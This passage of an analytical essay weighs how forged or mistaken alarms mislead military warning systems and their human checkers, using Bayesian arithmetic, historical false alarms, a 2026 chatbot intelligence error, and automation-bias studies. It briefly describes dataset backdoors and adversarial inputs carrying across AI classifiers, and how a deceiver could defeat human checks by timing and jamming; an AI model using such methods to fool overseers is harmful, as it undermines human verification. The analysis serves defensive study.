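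Access to secret sources is the best reason to doubt that a forged digital trail would mislead a major power for long. This reason is weaker for countries that lack such access and depend on allies or security companies. The evidence may also come too late, because a source in the right office has to be in place before the attack, and analysts need time to find and interpret what it provides. A government that relies on secret evidence usually cannot publish it, so its allies have to decide whether to take its word.

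Secret sources can also deceive. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States relied on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented his account of mobile biological weapons laboratories. Access to an enemy's servers can mislead too, if someone else is using them. In 2019 British and American agencies reported that Turla, a group widely linked to Russia, had taken over tools and servers belonging to Iranian hackers. Anyone who traced an intrusion back to those servers would have found real Iranian equipment, with no forged records to reveal the deception. The agencies eventually worked out what had happened, partly because they could see both groups' activity.

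### Unclaimed drones and cut cables

The type of weapon identified from the wreckage of a physical attack does not always show who used it. On 15 November 2022, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Early news reports, citing an American official, said that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, a NATO member. By the next day, Polish and NATO leaders thought it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile, a Soviet-designed type that Russia also uses. The first public attribution was wrong even though nobody had tried to deceive anyone.

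Drones make attribution harder because they are cheap, often contain commercial parts from many countries and can take off close to their target. In September 2025 drones closed Copenhagen Airport for several hours. Denmark's prime minister said she could not rule out Russia, but the public evidence did not establish who had flown them. Even a distinctive military design no longer reliably identifies the attacker. Russia builds its own version of Iran's Shahed attack drone, and the United States has developed a similar one. Software that correctly recognises a drone's design in a photograph could therefore still lead its users to blame the wrong country.

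When an undersea cable fails, investigators first have to work out whether it was attacked, because ships often damage cables by accident when they drag their anchors. In December 2024 Finland seized the tanker *Eagle S* after a power cable and several data cables to Estonia and elsewhere failed. Prosecutors accused the ship's officers of sabotage, which the officers denied, and in October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. The ship was registered in the Cook Islands and suspected of carrying Russian oil. Even proof that its anchor cut the cables would not have shown that a government ordered the damage.

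Since January 2025 a British-led operation called Nordic Warden has used AI to help pick out suspect ships in these waters, estimating the risk each poses to cables and pipelines partly from AIS position broadcasts. A saboteur could in principle use a false track, like those of the warships in 2021, to make it look as if an innocent ship had passed over a broken cable, though there is no known case of this. Investigators could compare the track with satellite images and examine the ship's anchor and marks on the seabed.

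Those checks take time. After explosions damaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines in September 2022, many Western politicians and commentators first suspected Russia, while Russia accused Britain and the United States. German investigators came to focus on a group of Ukrainians who had allegedly used a rented yacht to carry out the attack. The investigators obtained their first known arrest warrant in June 2024, 21 months after the explosions.

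## How much an alarm proves when someone may have forged it

The Nord Stream investigators had months to weigh their evidence, but an officer warned of incoming missiles may have a few minutes to decide how much to trust the warning. Even a small chance of forgery can make an alarm from an excellent detector weak evidence of an attack.

### Base rates and Bayes' rule

An alarm is weaker evidence of an attack when real attacks are rare. Axelsson (1999) explains why in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, using the example of a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. The disease affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, the test finds 99 of the 100 who are sick, but it also flags 9,999 healthy people. A patient who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The 99% accuracy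 figure makes it easy to forget the base rate, which here is one in 10,000.

Axelsson was writing about software that detects computer intrusions. In a small network that records a million events a day, perhaps 20 come from intruders. Even if the software caught all 20, it would have to raise false alarms on only about 1 in 100,000 harmless events for two thirds of its alarms to be real.

Bayes' rule turns this reasoning into a formula. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not, so that a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4:

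odds of attack after the alarm = odds before it × (chance of an alarm if there is an attack ÷ chance of an alarm if there is none)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. If nobody forges anything, it is the hit rate d divided by the honest false-alarm rate a.

Take an imaginary missile-warning system with d = 0.99 and a = one in a million. Before the alarm, its operators think there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an attack is under way. The likelihood ratio is 990,000, which raises the odds from 1 to 9,999 to about 99 to 1. The alarm means a 99% chance of attack. (I chose these numbers, and the ones that follow, to make the arithmetic clear. They don't describe any real system.)

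Warning centres can estimate a from their record of honest errors, which recur, but they have no such record of forgeries. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) reports that between 1977 and 1983 American officers held 43 to 255 low-level conferences a year about possible missile launches. They held either none or two a year at the next level, which usually requires a second sensor to confirm the launch. No conference is known to have reached the top level, where a leader decides whether to fire back.

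### Adding a forger

Suppose that when there is no attack, there is a chance f that someone attempts a forgery, and a chance s that the attempt sets off the alarm. A false alarm can now come about in two ways. Either nobody attempts a forgery and the detector errs by itself, which has probability (1 − f)a, or someone attempts one and it works, which has probability fs. The two cannot happen together, so their probabilities add up, and an alarm multiplies the odds of attack by

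d / ((1 − f)a + fs).

If f is 0.001 and s is 0.5, the chance of a forged alarm is 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the chance of an accidental false alarm. The likelihood ratio drops from 990,000 to about 1,976, and the chance that an alarm signals a real attack falls from 99% to 16.5%.

Engineers might respond by cutting the detector's honest errors a hundredfold, to one in 100 million, an improvement a contractor could truthfully advertise. Without forgers, an alarm would then be 99.99% likely to be real. With the forger, the likelihood would still be 16.5%, because honest errors were already only about one in 500 of the false alarms.

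Courts have had a similar problem with DNA. A laboratory can report a false match because two people happen to share a profile, or because someone switched the samples or misread the result. *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence* (Thompson, Taroni and Aitken, 2003) derives a likelihood ratio with the same structure as the one above. In its example, police find a suspect by searching a database, and the other evidence puts the odds of guilt at 1 to 1,000. If the chance of a coincidental match is one in a billion and the laboratory never errs, a match raises the odds to a million to one. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of laboratory error, a match raises them to only 10 to 1. At that error rate, the rarity of the profile hardly matters. If a coincidental match were a thousand times more likely, the odds would still be 9.9 to 1.

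Courts demanded good statistics on coincidental DNA matches, which scientists could calculate, but accepted DNA evidence without statistics on error, which were hard to obtain. Anyone who buys a threat detector because its measured false-alarm rate is low is making the same mistake.

### What a second sensor adds

The American rule that two independent systems must each indicate an attack is meant to guard against a single unreliable sensor. Military planners call this rule dual phenomenology because satellites detect the heat of a launch and radar detects the missile in flight.

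If the example included a second sensor of a different kind, with the same hit rate and rate of honest errors, both sensors would report an attack in 98% of real attacks (0.99 × 0.99). If their honest errors are independent, both would err at once one time in a trillion, so without a forger their agreement would be practically proof of an attack. But if a forger who tries has a 5% chance of fooling both, the likelihood ratio is about 19,600, and the chance of a real attack when both sensors report one is 66%.

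That is far better than 16.5%, and the whole gain comes from the forger's lower chance of success. A second sensor helps only as much as it makes forgery harder. If every signal that fooled the first sensor also fooled the second, the probability of a real attack when both raised an alarm would be 16.4%. This is slightly lower than with one alarm alone because a real attack is less likely to trigger both sensors than one. The probability would return to 99% only if the forger's chance of fooling both were about 1 in 1,000.

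Two sensors that rely on different physics are harder to fool than one, but a single decoy can be designed to fool both. The Aerospace Corporation's *Spoofing*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, describes decoys that imitate both the radar echo and the heat of a ballistic missile. In that entry, the decoys are meant to distract and exhaust missile defences.

A forger might also bypass the sensors and tamper with the computers that combine their data. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* describes a 1980 incident in which a faulty computer chip at NORAD, the North American air-defence command, indicated that missiles were on their way. Comparing satellite data with radar data does not catch a fault that lies outside both systems. Someone who could cause such a fault deliberately would have only one obstacle to overcome, however many sensors were in use.

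Shared training data can link two systems in a less visible way. Models that learn from the same pictures tend to make the same mistakes, which helps explain why an adversarial input designed to fool one model often fools another. A backdoor in a popular dataset could end up in both a satellite company's classifier and an army's drone software. If both then report a launcher, the two reports may be no stronger evidence than one.

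Agreement among allied governments also proves less when they rely on the same intelligence. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, models an alliance whose members vote on whether to retaliate. The model treats their errors as independent, which Aambø admits is highly unlikely because allies share intelligence. If each of four members independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, all four will be wrong once in 160,000 cases. If all four rely on a single report that has a 5% chance of being forged, they will all be wrong once in 20.

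Unanimous agreement can be a reason for suspicion. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) considers a police line-up in which witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. One line-up in a hundred is so badly run that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. Starting from even odds, three unanimous witnesses make guilt about 94% likely, but ten make it only about 59% likely, because ten witnesses at a properly run line-up would rarely all agree. By the same reasoning, if forged attacks look more consistent than real ones, perfectly consistent evidence of an attack should worry an analyst, but there have been too few real nuclear attacks to know whether they do.

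The two-sensor rule has historically been weakest in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, write that at times of high tension NORAD would need a positive report from only one kind of sensor, and would count the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack. Blair also found that NORAD gave strategic intelligence (general evidence that an enemy might be about to strike) the same weight as satellites or radar. Fear of war plus one false alarm could therefore have produced a high-confidence warning. A crisis should raise the estimated odds of attack before any alarm sounds, but it should not count as a sensor report, because a forger can wait for a crisis before faking an alarm.

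### When an alarm justifies action

How likely an attack must be before a government acts depends on the costs of being wrong. Let W be the extra harm from striking when there was no attack, and M the extra harm from failing to strike when there was one. If the probability of attack is p, striking avoids an expected harm of pM and risks an expected harm of (1 − p)W. Striking is the better choice when the first is larger, which happens when

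p > W / (W + M).

In odds, the threshold is W to M. Thompson and colleagues apply the same rule to juries. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which implies convicting only when the odds of guilt are at least 10 to 1, or 91%. Thomas Starkie put the number at 99 guilty people, which implies a threshold of 99%.

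A leader who considered a mistaken strike and a missed attack equally bad would act on any probability of attack above 50%. In the example, that leader would strike when the two sensors agreed, with a one in three chance of starting a war over a forgery. Blackstone's standard would require a much higher probability than the two sensors provide.

W and M both depend on the action. Sending up a fighter to look does little harm if the alarm is false, so even 16.5% is ample reason to send one. For a nuclear strike, W is enormous, and M depends on what the government would lose by waiting. A country with missile submarines that can survive a first strike loses relatively little, because it can still retaliate the next day. A country that fears losing its whole arsenal has a larger M and therefore a lower threshold. This is one reason to worry about China's developing ability to launch a counterstrike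 before the first enemy warheads explode. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, that ability gives false signals more opportunity to cause escalation.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that responding to every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and it proposes rules based on waiting times instead. A network administrator can usually wait before responding, but a missile-warning officer can wait a few minutes at most.

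It might seem that a government should always demand near certainty before it retaliates. Aambø's model shows a cost of doing so. An attacker who would gain B from an unpunished attack and lose C if punished will attack when the chance of retaliation is below B / (B + C). A defender known to require overwhelming proof may fall below that line, so M has to include some loss of deterrence. (These sums also assume a single possible attacker; with several suspects, the odds of each one's guilt need updating separately.)

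### Alarms meant to be disbelieved

A forger may want a defender to stop believing alarms, rather than to strike by mistake. Axelsson mentions an old piece of advice to defeat burglar alarms in the daytime, when frequent false alarms have made the guards lax.

Forgeries meant to make a defender distrust alarms can work even when they are exposed, because each exposed forgery is more evidence that alarms are usually false. In the single-sensor example, if f rises to 1 in 100, an alarm means only a 2% chance of attack, and an alarm caused by real missiles looks the same as a false one. Wehsener and colleagues list both paralysis and inadvertent escalation as possible results of poisoned data. Players in their tabletop exercise already trusted advice from machines less than advice from people, so a few public failures might be enough to make officers ignore a system.

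The usual historical example is the October 1973 war. Tovy's *From Maneuvers to War* says the Egyptian army had held spring and autumn manoeuvres since 1968, so Israeli intelligence knew the plan for the autumn 1973 exercise and judged it routine. Egypt called up about 140,000 reservists on 27 September and released many of them on 4 October, two days before it attacked. In the weeks before the exercise, convoys had repeatedly carried bridging equipment to the Suez Canal, hidden some of it there and driven back west, to avoid alerting Israeli intelligence. Israel had counted on 24 to 48 hours' warning and got about ten. The exercises had made a build-up on the canal nearly as likely without an attack as with one. Its likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, so under Bayes' rule it was almost no evidence of an attack.

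Ahram Online's *Fifty years on*, an Egyptian account, describes a deliberate strategy of forcing Israel to put its forces on alert periodically until it grew used to Egyptian manoeuvres. Israel did go on alert in April and May 1973, at some expense, after reports that Egypt was about to attack. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, had said war was unlikely, and his standing rose when none came.

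Tovy writes that it is unclear whether Egypt really meant to attack that May, so the spring alert may have been a sound response to a plan that Egypt then postponed. Israeli analysts had another reason to doubt that Egypt would attack, a theory known as "the Concept", which held that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike targets deep inside Israel. They had rated an Egyptian attack as unlikely since the ceasefire of August 1970, according to The Cairo Review's *Israel and the United States Did Not See the 1973 War Coming*. The Concept made war seem less likely to them before they looked at the canal, and the exercises weakened the evidence they found there. Either might have been enough to mislead them, and one war isn't enough evidence to tell their effects apart. The sensors made no errors, since the troops and bridges were real.

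### A number nobody knows

The obvious objection to all this is that nobody can know f. There is no public case from which to calculate a rate, and the figure of 0.001 that produced such a dramatic result was invented. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* acknowledges a broader version of the problem. Probabilities in nuclear warning are degrees of belief that may rest on very little evidence, so the figures may be "fuzzy". The example's conclusion does depend heavily on f:

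| Chance of a forgery attempt (f) | Attack probability after one alarm | Attack probability when two sensors agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 94.3% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 66.0% | 95.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16.5% | 66.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.9% | 16.4% |

Someone who thinks forgery is a one-in-a-million event can go on trusting the alarm, and the formula cannot prove them wrong. But theirs is a strong claim, because with one sensor, forged alarms outnumber honest ones once f exceeds 2 in a million. Reducing the detector's honest errors lowers that threshold, so users of a better detector have to take even smaller chances of forgery into account.

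f also matters when its value is uncertain. Suppose an officer is 90% confident that no adversary can attempt such a forgery, and thinks that otherwise f is 1 in 100. Averaged over both possibilities, f is 1 in 1,000, so a single alarm still means only a 16.5% chance that the threat is real, rather than 99%.

An officer can often do without the number. Once forged alarms outnumber honest ones, the result depends almost entirely on how likely a forgery is compared with an attack. If a crisis makes both ten times as likely, the probability that the attack is real stays at 16.5%. People who know the politics may have a defensible view on whether this adversary is more likely to attack tonight than somebody is to fake an attack. If they cannot settle on one kind of forger, they can average over several. *Statistical Decision Making for Authentication and Intrusion Detection* (2009) does this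 for unknown intruders, and derives an upper bound on how probable the observed data would be if an adversary had produced them.

The value of f depends on somebody's choice, so it can change in response to what the defender does. *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (2019) describes a model in which a sender decides whether to deceive, knowing that a detector may expose the deception, and a receiver decides how to act on the message and any warning. In such a game, a forger gains more from faking an alarm that reliably triggers a military response than one that officers always check against other evidence. A past without forgeries is therefore a poor guide to f once a government announces that it will act on a new system's alarms. The chance s that a forgery works is easier to learn, because defenders can try to forge their own alarms and count how often they succeed.

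## Whether people catch a false machine warning

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly placed parts for a nuclear weapons programme on board. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September, citing four people familiar with it. One source told CNN that the intelligence report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". An analyst had asked an AI chatbot about the ship's cargo, and the chatbot had misidentified it. Officials discovered the error and called off the boarding when aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready.

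The chatbot reported a threat that did not exist, and armed forces began to act on it. This is the closest public example of what a deceiver would hope to achieve, although nobody has alleged that anyone deceived the chatbot.

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that the analyst gave the chatbot intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and reached its false conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Its familiar format apparently made it look like conventional intelligence work. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

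Accounts differ on who caught the mistake. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst. According to CNN's own text, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), that analyst wrote the report, and other officials "dug deeper" just before the operation and found the error. AFP's account in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) agrees with CNN. So neither the person who used the chatbot nor the first people to act on the report caught the mistake.

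The story depends on anonymous sources. A Pentagon official would not discuss it with Europa Press. *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026), the agency's article, quotes a general commitment to rigorous verification. It is also unclear why officials looked at the report again. They had time because a cargo ship is slow and a boarding takes preparation. CNN's sources said the services have no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when they choose targets. They also said similar errors had happened before, as The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes.

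### What exposed earlier false alarms

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. A technician had loaded a training tape simulating a large attack into a live NORAD computer. *False Alarm*, a memorandum to President Carter, explains that the system was designed to automatically send such warnings to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The president's airborne command post took off without him.

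NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says staff doubted the warning because relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm and because the radar sites, when the warning centre contacted them, showed no missiles on their radars. Another account by the Union of Concerned Scientists credits satellite data instead of radar. Either way, staff found the error by checking sensors that the tape had not affected.

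Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who doubted that anyone would start a war with five missiles, had less evidence to work with in 1983. He also distrusted the new system. Decades later he told the BBC that other operators had seen no missiles, but that his instructions were to rely on the computer. He said he had never been sure the alarm was false, and put the odds at about even. He knew he was right only after about 23 minutes had passed and nothing had landed.

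In January 1995 a Russian radar detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but to the radar crew it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the radar crew had not been told. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who activated the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike. Within minutes, officers could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Analysts still disagree about how dangerous the incident was.

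| False alarm | What went wrong | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | A simulated attack entered a live computer | Other sensors showed no missiles |
| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Sunlight on clouds looked like launches | A five-missile attack seemed implausible, and no missiles arrived |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | A research rocket looked like a submarine's missile | Its path led away from Russia |
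| Chinese ship, 2026 | A chatbot misidentified cargo | Officials examined how an analyst had produced the report |

None of the three older cases involved machine learning, and the 1995 radar correctly detected a real rocket. In 1979 and 1995, new data showed within minutes that there was no attack. Petrov had to decide before such data arrived, which makes his case the most impressive of the four but also the least reassuring. An officer who thought the odds were even could reasonably have reported an attack.

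### When nobody stopped in time

In 1988, the crew of the *Vincennes* were fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off towards them, and they shot it down about seven minutes later. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own judgement. This account is slightly simplified, as the ship's recordings showed a climbing aircraft sending a civilian identification code, while crew members reported that it was descending and sending a military one.

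The machine's data were therefore better than the crew's reading of them, but the machine may still have contributed to the mistake. Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new track number. Some later analysts think the captain asked about the old number after the system had reassigned it to an American plane, which really was descending.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence crews accepted false warnings from their software and shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a mix of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, in an organisation that routinely defaulted to the automated settings. A British inquiry into the loss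 of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and that their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms.

The most recent case is harder to classify. On the night of 22 December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American jets returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One destroyed an F/A-18F, whose crew ejected in time, and the other passed a plane's length or two behind a second jet. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) summarises the navy's investigation.

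The strike group had spent several hours fending off drones and cruise missiles from Yemen. By one account, *Gettysburg*'s equipment for identifying friendly aircraft broke down 11 times a day on average. The data link that shared positions between ships kept dropping out, and the radar plane overhead had faults too. The crew had also reduced their own radar coverage to land a helicopter. People on watch did not know which identification functions were working.

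Even so, others in the strike group could see the mistake. A legal officer noticed friendly markings on a contact that others were treating as a cruise missile, and someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. The crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. *Gettysburg* had operated with the rest of the group for only seven of the previous 45 days, and investigators blamed a lack of joint training and a watch team that failed to challenge the captain. They concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available. The navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

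Nobody was deceiving any of these crews. Their errors included trusting a machine too much, disregarding good data, and relying on displays without knowing which parts had failed. A rule to distrust the machine would have helped the Patriot crews but not the crew of the *Vincennes*.

### What the experiments measured

Psychologists call the Patriot crews' error automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. The opposite error, rejecting trustworthy advice from a machine, is algorithm aversion. Incidents can show that both errors happen, but to learn how often, researchers have to give people wrong advice on purpose.

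Horowitz and Kahn tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person learned to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by features such as tail shape. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more pictures, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training, and randomized whether the advice was correct.

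People changed their answer 23% of the time. Among those advised by an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and how often they had used it. It was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people rely on AI too much, and that more knowledge corrects this.

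The pattern is believable, but the differences are modest, and changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, because some of the advice was right. People had also identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly on average, when guessing would have given 2.5, so they had good reason to listen to a tool that might be more accurate.

The 2026 study by Kahn and colleagues comes closer to measuring bias. They gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which the picture contained enough information to check the AI's advice. When that advice was wrong, the survey group switched to the wrong answer 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The 95% confidence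 intervals, 15.0% to 21.3% and 4.4% to 12.1%, do not overlap.

Cadets also paid more attention to how well an adviser had been tested. They switched after 8.5% of recommendations from a well-tested adviser and 4.6% from one still in training, while the public treated the two almost the same. This is good evidence that the cadets' trust was better calibrated to how reliable the advice was.

It is less clear why the cadets and the public differed. The researchers think military education probably helped but say they cannot prove it. The public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets took it in 2025. All the cadets attended one American academy, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The cadets also got 77% of practice answers right, against 52% for the public, although the adjustment should account for some of that gap.

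The study's second finding, which deserves less weight, is that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. Only about half of all trials included correct advice, so these figures would mean that people rejected it roughly nine times in ten. This is probably because the study counts advice as followed only if someone switched to it. A cadet who had given the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed would then count as having rejected the AI.

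Both experiments tested advice that was wrong at random, not because someone had deceived the machine, and in the easier rounds the picture contradicted the wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds because nobody could have checked the advice there, but an officer looking at a good forgery is in much the same position. The cadets also lacked the experience of officers, and no lives depended on their answers.

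Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found people make more automation-bias errors with a tool that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. This is especially worrying for deception, because forgeries make up a larger share of a better detector's false alarms, and its users are losing the habit of checking.

### A human in the loop

Governments usually respond to worries about military AI by promising that a person will have to approve any use of force. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Keating (2026) argues in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that the Chinese ship incident shows the limits of this promise, because people made every decision that led to the aborted boarding.

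Jacquelyn Schneider, a former air force intelligence officer who now studies wargames at Stanford, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who did not question where their data came from. With AI, she said, it is "so much easier to be confident" while seeing less of the data's origins. That seems right in the case of the ship, because an analyst writing the same report by hand would have had to look for a passage about nuclear components and would have noticed if there wasn't one.

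Human approval is still worth having, since software that ordered boardings by itself would presumably have boarded the ship. But approval is evidence that an alarm is real only if the person is more likely to approve real alarms than false ones. In the imaginary missile warning, the risk of forgery left a 16.5% chance that an alarm meant an attack. If an officer confirms 95% of real attacks and 20% of false alarms, confirmation raises that chance to 48%. If the officer sees only what the machine displays, and so confirms 90% of false alarms while still confirming 95% of real attacks, confirmation raises it to just 17%.

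To be more like the first officer, a person needs time, an independent source of information, access to the evidence behind the alarm, and permission to disagree with the alarm. The cases suggest that a serious lack of any one of these can be enough to cause a failure.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, while NORAD in 1979 had eight minutes and used them to call the radar sites. Extra time helps only if people have something to check the warning against. On *Gettysburg*, the data link, the identification equipment and the radar plane were all meant to provide independent checks, but all three were unreliable that night.

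The readers of the ship report could not see the evidence behind it, because they received the finished document without the chatbot's answer or the manifest. The same problem arises with old data. On the first day of the Iran war, an American strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children, at a school in Minab. Keating writes that the likely cause was outdated data, and that questions remain about the role of the Maven Smart System. Palantir has since changed the software so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target. This should catch outdated information, but it may not catch forged information if the second review uses the same sources.

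Whether people may disagree with a machine depends more on their organisation than on the individual. Petrov went against his instructions, and his superiors later reprimanded him for failing to fill in his log. On *Gettysburg*, people who had doubts did not press them hard enough. Keating also cites a report in *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli outlet, that soldiers in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for an AI targeting system called Lavender, which made errors in as many as 10% of cases. Kahn and colleagues think some early reporting on Lavender was probably wrong, including the claim that operators had only seconds to decide. They attribute its use to the level of confidence that commanders chose to accept. If so, the soldiers may have been following a rule to trust the machine rather than showing bias, in which case training them to be more sceptical would have changed little.

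The US military is adopting AI faster than it is putting these conditions in place. Schuler notes that organisations use different systems and safety procedures, and that there is no single standard for verifying AI output. By February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

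### How a deceiver can defeat the checks

An accidental false alarm usually conflicts with other evidence, because nobody has arranged for the evidence to agree. The 1979 tape made missiles appear on NORAD's screens but had no effect on the radars. A deceiver who knows how officers check alarms can try to remove the conflict or keep anyone from noticing it.

The easiest way for an adversary to get a false warning believed may be to choose when it arrives. The crew of the *Gettysburg* made their mistake after hours of real attacks, with friendly and hostile aircraft in the same sky. NORAD's staff were sceptical in 1979 partly because US-Soviet relations were calm. No adversary chose the timing in either case.

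A deceiver can also interfere with the second source. Blocking it, rather than making it confirm the false alarm, may be enough, especially if officers treat a lost sensor as a sign of attack. Jamming could have caused much the same loss of shared positions that *Gettysburg* experienced because of ordinary faults.

People can also catch a false warning by judging whether the attack is plausible. Petrov's doubts about an attack with only five missiles are well known to those who study nuclear warning, so a deceiver would presumably avoid such an odd scenario. The false attack in 1979 was as large as anyone could have expected, but the radars still exposed it. A deceiver would probably find it easier to anticipate people's judgements about plausibility than to forge measurements from an independent sensor.

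People have one advantage over software, which is that an attacker can rehearse in private against a copied model but not against a watch officer. The officer might phone a friend at another base or remember a similar glitch from last month. The attacker has to defeat every check that somebody might think of, without knowing which to expect. This advantage shrinks as procedures become more standardised and as officers rely on the same fused display for all their information, and it disappears if they have no time to do anything unexpected.

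### Which incidents become famous

These incidents are not a random sample, and their selection could mislead in either direction. People caught all of the famous false nuclear alarms. Missing one might have led to a war that few historians survived to record. A record with no failures is therefore weaker evidence of safety here than it would be for elevators, whose failures would still be recorded.

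The best-known false alarms are the frightening ones, so they may exaggerate the danger. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, said after the 1979 incident that "false alerts of this kind are not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. American officers held at least 301 low-level conferences about possible missile launches in the seven years from 1977, and none led to a launch. If all 301 had been equally difficult tests, the chance of failing any one of them would probably be below 1%. But most were probably easy, and even a 1% failure rate would mean a disaster every two or three years at 43 conferences a year.

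Friendly-fire cases have the opposite bias, because a navy investigates when a crew shoots down the wrong aircraft but rarely publishes anything when an operator doubts a warning and decides to wait. The ship incident became public only because four people talked to CNN, and the similar errors they mentioned have not been reported in any detail.

So the incidents cannot show how often people catch false warnings. They are better evidence of what it takes to catch one. The same few factors separate the successes from the failures, and the shootdowns do not share the bias in the nuclear record, because investigators survived to report what went wrong. The experiments do measure how often people catch false warnings, but only for people identifying pictures of aircraft with nothing at stake. Neither the incidents nor the experiments cover an adversary who set out to defeat the checks. The nearest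 case is the Cuban pilot who reported seeing the CIA's ghost aircraft.

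## Retaliating when the culprit is uncertain

In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, someone broke into Pentagon computer networks. The attacks seemed to come from Abu Dhabi. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the United States even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses this episode, known as Solar Sunrise, as an example of misidentification. It models mathematically when a victim should retaliate if it may have the wrong culprit, and how attackers behave when they know the victim may be mistaken.

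### One victim, several suspects

The model has several potential attackers and one defender. At most one potential attacker at a time has an opportunity to attack, and it decides whether to do so. The defender then sees a signal, which represents everything it knows about the incident, from the style of the code to a threat detector's output. The signal can lead to a false alarm, a missed attack or misattribution. The defender gains by punishing the guilty, perhaps because this disrupts an attack still under way, and loses by punishing anyone else.

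Let p(A) be the chance that suspect A attacks, and e(A) the chance of seeing this particular evidence if A did. Let p(0) and e(0) be the same chances for the case in which nobody attacks. Bayes' rule, extended to several suspects, then gives

chance that A is guilty = p(A)e(A) / [p(0)e(0) + p(A)e(A) + p(B)e(B) + …].

The model sets the harm of hitting an innocent party at 1 and the value of retaliating at y. The defender retaliates against A if y is larger than the chance that A is innocent. With y = 0.25, for example, the defender has to be more than 75% sure that A is guilty.

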